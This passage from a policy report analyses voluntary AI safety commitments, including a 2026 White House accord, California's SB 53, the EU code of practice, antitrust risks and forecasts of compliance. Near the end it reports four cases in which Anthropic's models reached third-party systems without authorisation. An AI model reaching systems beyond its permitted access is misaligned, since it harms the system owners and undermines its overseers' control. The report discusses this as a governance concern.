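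The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is the closest thing the accord has to a monitor. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its attention to the accord may not last, because it also has to reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The Secure by Design pledge lost much of its force when the officials who ran it left.

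The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. It had not released the framework by early September, so outsiders could not measure uptake. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework.

### Laws that build on voluntary frameworks

Governments have turned parts of the companies' policies into law. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar ones. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York then began to require such frameworks.

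| Law | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models; assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable ones | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report serious incidents | January 2027 |

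The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most large Western developers signed all of it. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the Act and have to show in some other way that they meet the obligations covered by the chapters they didn't sign.

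Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments before it refused to sign the code, and it later signed the 2026 accord. The code is the only framework in this group that a regulator would use to judge whether a company was obeying the law. One refusal isn't much evidence, and Meta's objections to the text may have been sincere, but the refusal suggests that signing a framework with no penalty reveals little about what a company will accept when a penalty exists.

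California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't specify how safe a model must be. A developer must also publish a report on a new model by the day it releases the model, a deadline the White House text had left open.

The drawback is that a company writes the rules it will have to obey. A vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one, and the company can change the text if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic has dealt with this by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover its legal duties and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect.

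#### Did companies improve before the deadlines?

Several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published their frameworks around the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. If the threat of regulation drove uptake, companies should have strengthened their frameworks shortly before each law took effect. All 12 frameworks that METR counted predate SB 53, but a public, voluntary deadline explains the timing better than a Californian law that didn't yet exist. However, the EU's AI Act was already in force and experts were drafting its code of practice, so companies may have had both the deadline and EU regulation in mind.

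xAI published only a draft at the time of the summit and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and released the final text in August 2025, a few weeks after signing the EU code's safety chapter. The sequence fits the idea that legal pressure helped, but xAI had also released a major new model in July and faced criticism over its missing safety documents. A single date can't separate these causes.

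Anthropic's version history shows no rush to revise its policy before legal deadlines. The company revised it in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, then left it unchanged for nine months, during which the EU duties and SB 53 took effect. It published four versions between February and May 2026. The May 2025 revision came just before Anthropic needed the ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, so that model's release explains the timing better than any law does.

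New documents are not always better, since some revisions removed commitments while others added detail or oversight. A proper test would score successive versions of each company's document against the same criteria and compare developers subject to a law with similar developers that aren't.

A company's openness can also look more voluntary than it is when it overlaps with legal duties. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new risk reports broadly match what the company must already tell authorities in California and the EU. Publishing the reports still helps outsiders, but Anthropic would have had to do much of the underlying work anyway.

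### Competition and antitrust law

An agreement among all the leading developers would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. But a private agreement would be legally risky, because US antitrust law prohibits competitors from unreasonably restricting trade. If developers jointly delayed their best models, customers would have less choice and might pay more.

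On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives can hold similar opinions without having made one. All four companies have also kept releasing stronger models, which makes an agreement to slow down seem less likely. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and company lawyers may advise against discussing a pause with rivals at all.

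AI developers that agreed on a pause could lose an antitrust case even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers would probably find it easier to defend shared testing methods or warnings about attacks, which don't reduce what customers can buy.

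Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with milder forms of cooperation, but it would protect companies that wanted to pause together less, because private customers could still sue.

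An antitrust exemption could let the largest developers agree on standards that smaller rivals can't afford, or use safety as a reason to avoid competing on price. It also wouldn't bind developers abroad or companies that preferred to stay out. Under the 2026 accord, participating companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The presence of government officials may reassure them, but an informal accord can't change antitrust law.

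Antitrust law also can't explain most of the changes in company policy. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to keep its promise, and Google could have published its model card on time without consulting a competitor. Antitrust risk matters mainly for commitments that make sense only if several companies keep them.

### What a few newsworthy cases can show

These cases are not a random sample, because journalists report a dropped promise more readily than one that a company quietly keeps for years. The news therefore probably makes reversals look more common than they are, but it also omits breaches that nobody outside the company discovers.

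Anthropic appears so often partly because it made unusually precise promises and kept the old versions online. If it had promised in 2023 only to "consider" a pause, it would have had no commitment to drop in 2026. A comparison based on broken promises therefore favours companies that promised little.

Google's late model card shows that a rich and experienced company can fail to make a simple disclosure on time, and the ASL-3 safeguards show that a voluntary promise can lead a company to accept real burdens. These cases can't show how often either happens, because that would require a list of every dated promise the companies made, drawn up before anyone knew which ones would be kept.

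## What the earlier record predicts for voluntary AI commitments

The records of 5G, cybersecurity baselines and export controls suggest that AI companies will carry out the cheap parts of their commitments and delay or rewrite the expensive ones. Predictions about sponsors, customers and regulators have weaker support because the governments and small businesses studied faced different pressures than AI developers do.

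### Seven factors and what they predict

The third column rates only the evidence from the earlier cases.

| Factor | Prediction for AI companies | Earlier evidence | Nearest AI equivalent | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | Uptake falls as cost rises | Fairly strong | Delayed releases; staff and computing power spent on safety | Companies keep promises that cost them months of sales |
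| Rivals' conduct | Companies drop costly promises that rivals don't share | Moderate | A rival sells a similar model with weaker safeguards | A company holds back a model while rivals sell equivalents |
| Customer and insurer demand | Uptake rises where buyers ask for proof | Fairly strong for customers, weak for insurers | Business and government contracts | Companies whose buyers ask for proof do no better |
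| Capacity | Small developers lag behind | Fairly strong for small firms, weak for rich governments | Safety staff and reliable test methods | Small developers follow through as often as large ones |
| Dependence on a powerful sponsor | Companies that need the US government do what it asks | Moderate, and only for states | Federal contracts and export licences | Dependent companies ignore its requests |
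| Independent checking | Uptake rises where outsiders check and failure has a price | Moderate | External auditors and government testers | Audited companies break as many promises as others |
| Threat of regulation | Uptake rises before a credible, dated law | Mixed | State and EU laws; a binding version of the 2026 accord | Policies stay the same as a legal deadline approaches |

Cost is the best-supported factor because governments, small businesses and states with exporters to protect all showed the same pattern. Dependence on a sponsor is the hardest factor to apply to AI because no commercial relationship closely resembles military protection.

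### The predictions against the AI record

In the White House scores, fewer companies got credit for more demanding promises. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Seven got credit for a forum that shares information about risks, and only two for giving the government non-public information. The difficulty of the promise may not be the only reason, since a company can't share such information with a government that hasn't agreed to receive it.

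Customer demand also seems to matter. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. At most three showed they had a programme to catch insiders who might steal model weights. Few buyers ask about such programmes, and companies have reasons to keep them quiet. Customers can also push against safety, as some did when they complained about Anthropic's filters. Insurers may be leaving the market instead of setting conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that insurers were retreating from AI cover because claims could reach billions of dollars.

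Other results fit the earlier record poorly. Eight of the 20 Seoul signers had not published a full safety framework by December 2025, although publishing one costs little. A shortage of staff does not explain this either, because the eight included IBM and Samsung, which employ far more people than Cohere or Magic, and both of those smaller companies had published one. The eight may have thought that their own models posed no severe risk and that a framework was therefore irrelevant to them.

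Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise fits the predictions about cost and rivals. But its scores had been among the highest, so a high score is a poor guide to which promises will last. The company also accepted the considerable cost of its ASL-3 safeguards although it faced no legal penalty for refusing, so a voluntary promise can survive some expense. It is easy to find a theory that fits a known decision, so a forecast made in advance would be a harder test of these predictions.

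Rival companies can weaken one another's standards without breaking their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the framework scores, found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors. If two rivals each accept any risk that adds little to what the other's model already poses, each release raises the amount of risk the other will accept.

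*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted 30 percent of the material changes and described about another third only in general terms. Zhu counted a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened, which raises the 75 percent figure somewhat. A language model did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

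The evidence on sponsors is ambiguous. American companies were more likely than others to publish a framework, but they had promised to do so at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, not to Washington alone. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell cloud services to federal agencies, did not sign the 2026 accord. The government can hurt a developer. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) reports that worries about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models led to an export-control action on 12 June. But a sponsor may not want costly safety measures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms offered to companies in September as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

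The threat of regulation is hard to test because the signals conflict. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

### The fall from endorsement to implementation

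The 5G toolbox and the Seoul commitments both lost participants at each level that anyone has counted.

| Level | 5G toolbox, 2023 | Seoul commitments, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 27 states | 20 companies |
| Adoption | 21 states with powers to restrict suppliers, and three more preparing them | 12 companies with a safety framework, and two more with a partial one |
| Implementation | 10 states using the powers | No full count; at least two companies, according to the AI Safety Index |
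| Effect | Not measured | Not measured |

Adoption was lower among the AI companies (60 percent) than among EU states (78 percent), even though writing a policy is much easier than passing a law. The companies had also chosen to sign, while the toolbox covered some reluctant governments. But the companies had only 19 months, compared with more than three years for the states.

Nobody can yet say whether AI companies have done better or worse than governments at implementation. The two companies in the table are Anthropic and Meta, but the index covers only seven of the 20 signers. The true number could be anywhere from two to all 12 companies with a framework, or 10 to 60 percent of signers. The figure for 5G, 37 percent, is near the middle of that range.

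Another difference between the levels is that a national law lets a government give orders to others, whereas a safety framework is a company's instructions to itself. Many AI commitments apply only once a model becomes dangerous enough, so a developer that has never built such a model may have taken no action without breaking its commitments, much like a country with no Huawei equipment to restrict.

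### A forecast for the 2026 accord

The accord is a useful test because its outcome isn't known yet. The internal team, the auditor and the roadmap for technical controls are due by 31 December 2026, and the minimum standards and board review are due by 31 January 2027.

| Part of the accord | Forecast | What to check in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | On time, often with existing staff | Whether it can delay a release |
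| External auditor | Hired on time | Who chose the auditor, and what it may see |
| Roadmap | On time, in general terms | Whether it has dates and the company meets them |
| Minimum standards | On time, close to existing practice | Whether the text is public and changed anything |
| Board review | Late at one or more companies | Whether members are independent and ordered any fixes |
| Completed audit | Late or in name only | Whether anyone publishes the findings, including failures |
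| Legal force | Unlikely during 2027 | A bill or rule with a start date |

At least five of the six companies will probably have named a team and an auditor by the end of January, because hiring and announcements are cheap and easy to see, and the White House itself published the deadlines. For some companies, a team that checks whether controls work may be new. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 frameworks no points for involving internal audit, although a company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

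The standards due in January are internal, so each company can write down roughly what it already does, and Downs and colleagues would expect companies to do so. There is no sign yet that the accord requires a stricter standard, meaning one that would stop or delay a planned release.

Completed audits are the part of the commitments most likely to disappoint, because they have no deadline and each company hires its own auditor, which will want the contract renewed. By the end of 2027, probably no more than two companies will have published findings detailed enough to show outsiders what failed.

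The promise to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways is different, because a company could try hard to keep it and still fail. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached third-party systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. How soon a company reports an incident, and what it then changes, would be better evidence of whether it had ignored the accord than the incident itself. The task force has warned developers that it won't tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system for reporting incidents.

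Government attention may not last long enough to check the harder parts of the accord. The task force has 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI, which takes it to around 12 February, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline. The government's testing centre could keep checking, but its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Testers who answer to the White House may find it awkward to say that its accord is failing.

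SpaceX's AI business, xAI, missed its deadline for a safety framework, which suggests it will be the slowest of the six companies. If it finishes a serious audit before Anthropic or Google does, past conduct is a worse predictor than it seems.

The forecast as a whole would be too pessimistic if three or more companies published audits during 2027 that found serious failures, and those companies then fixed the failures or held back a model. It would be too optimistic if two or more companies hadn't hired an auditor by the end of January.

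### Objections to the comparison

The findings on alliances and coalition governments may not apply to companies, which have no armies to protect them and no parliaments to overrule their leaders. The findings on cost are more likely to apply, because the British certificate data and the studies of the chemical industry are about companies. But most of those companies were not competing with a few rivals for a new market, so the baselines probably understate how much competition matters in AI.

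Only a few AI developers matter, so statistical tests are very weak. Suppose the three accord signers with the most federal business met every deadline and the other three missed them all. Chance would produce that exact split one time in 20. Small numbers were less of a problem for export controls on chipmaking tools, where agreement among three countries covered most of the advanced machines. The accord covers a smaller part of its market because Chinese developers, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft are outside it.

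AI also changes faster than a phone network. Operators replace perhaps 10 to 15 percent of their equipment in a year, while Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in little more than three years, according to METR's list. A promise may change before anyone has tested it. The 5G record is therefore a poor guide to how long AI companies will take, but it may still be a good guide to the order of steps, with documents and powers coming first and costly restrictions later. Delay is also more dangerous when a technology changes quickly. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved safety by learning from accidents, while some AI accidents could be irreversible.

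AI companies write their own commitments, as did the governments that agreed on the toolbox and the Wassenaar lists. The main difference is that an AI developer can revise its framework without anyone's consent, whereas no EU member can rewrite the toolbox alone. A company that has kept its current policy may therefore still have abandoned what it promised two years ago. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further and argues, largely correctly, that developers also define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

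Keeping a voluntary commitment tends to become more expensive for a successful AI company over time, because the company gives up future revenue. A 5G ban becomes cheaper if the government waits and operators stop buying high-risk equipment, although German operators kept buying it. Suppose an operator has 100 high-risk antennas, buys no more of them and replaces 12 a year. After five years, a ban would force it to replace only 40 early. By contrast, if an AI company earns 100 a month and its revenue doubles every year, delaying three months of sales costs up to 300 today and up to 1,200 two years from now, although it may recover some of the money later. If this pattern holds, AI commitments should weaken with age, and a company's early good conduct is not much reassurance that it will keep its promises later.

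### Lessons other writers have drawn

Most published comparisons are with aviation and nuclear power, where voluntary programmes have a better reputation than the 5G toolbox. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to better safety in both industries, and that similar initiatives could make good use of AI companies' expertise. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* presents voluntary practice as a normal step towards law, because it shows that a rule is workable. Early airlines adopted shared standards through their associations, and American aviation rules later built on those standards.

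Both industries have also long had a strong regulator. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants, but a federal agency could already shut a plant down. The two industries' success is therefore weak evidence that voluntary measures work without legal backing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that self-regulation alone will probably be insufficient, but that it can build the expertise and institutions that formal rules will need.

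Some writers would give companies a financial interest in safety rather than rely on trust. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that each developer will take too little care, because one careless developer could ruin the whole industry while its competitors bear most of the loss. It proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer acting as the industry's central self-regulator. This might give insurers more influence than they had over the British baseline, but insurers would still have to be willing to take on the risk.

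*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) reaches a more hopeful result with a mathematical model. Developers in the model choose whether to commit to acting safely, and peers or an institution punish those who break their commitment. In a short race to dominate a market, this arrangement led to good outcomes for society in every scenario, whereas punishing all risk-taking sometimes did not. But these outcomes depend on punishment, which the White House accord lacks.

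Others are much more pessimistic. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, compares the AI companies' assurances with those of the early internet and social media firms. Griffin works for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which competes with some of the companies concerned. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, studied disasters such as Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle, and found that people had known about the dangers beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They warn that audits and documentation can become rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also warns against following fixed procedures superficially, although it too takes nuclear power as a model.

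The optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they compare AI to different industries. A plane crash is public and hurts every airline, so airlines have a shared reason to prevent one. Social media harms were gradual and easier to dispute. Model theft or a hidden flaw in a safety test may go unnoticed for a long time, which makes those parts of AI safety more like social media than aviation.

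### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks five common remedies by how well the earlier cases show that they change behaviour.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal backing | Nearly all tanker owners fitted separate ballast tanks once ports could detain ships without the right certificate | California's law didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pause promise |
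| 2 | Outside audit | British firms get certificates because customers and government buyers ask for them | Safer firms may be the ones that seek certificates |
| 3 | Named duties | Officials can count firms that meet Britain's five controls, but not users of the open-ended US framework | It makes uptake easier to measure, not necessarily higher |
| 4 | Deadlines | Several AI companies published frameworks around the Paris summit | The EU opened proceedings against 23 of 27 states over a binding deadline |
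| 5 | Public reporting | It lets outsiders find gaps and compare companies | Companies can stop reporting |

Legal backing works best for duties that inspectors can easily check. The tanker rule named a piece of equipment, whereas it is legally unclear what would violate California's AI law, as Stelling and colleagues note. Even a strong regulator can fail if it relies on the company's evidence. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military aircraft. The two versions differed in important ways, and the 737 MAX later had fatal crashes.

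An audit works only if someone acts on its findings. Customers did so in Britain, and port officials did for oil tankers. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that some technical proofs of good conduct mean little unless a trusted third party certifies them, and a group of companies checking itself can't provide one. The accord's auditors could fill that role if customers or officials see their reports, but an audit seen only by the company's board is closer to private advice.

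Public reporting ranks last because publicity alone has rarely been enough. Zhu notes that an index of AI developers' transparency rose at first and then fell. But reporting takes little effort, and the other remedies work poorly without it. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report on their commitments six months after making them, which for the accord means the end of March 2027.

Zhu proposes that companies also list every change to a commitment when they revise a framework. California already requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying everything it altered. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up copy of each new version. The marked-up copy of version 3.1 of its policy showed all five material changes from version 3.0, while the company's written summaries clearly identified only three.
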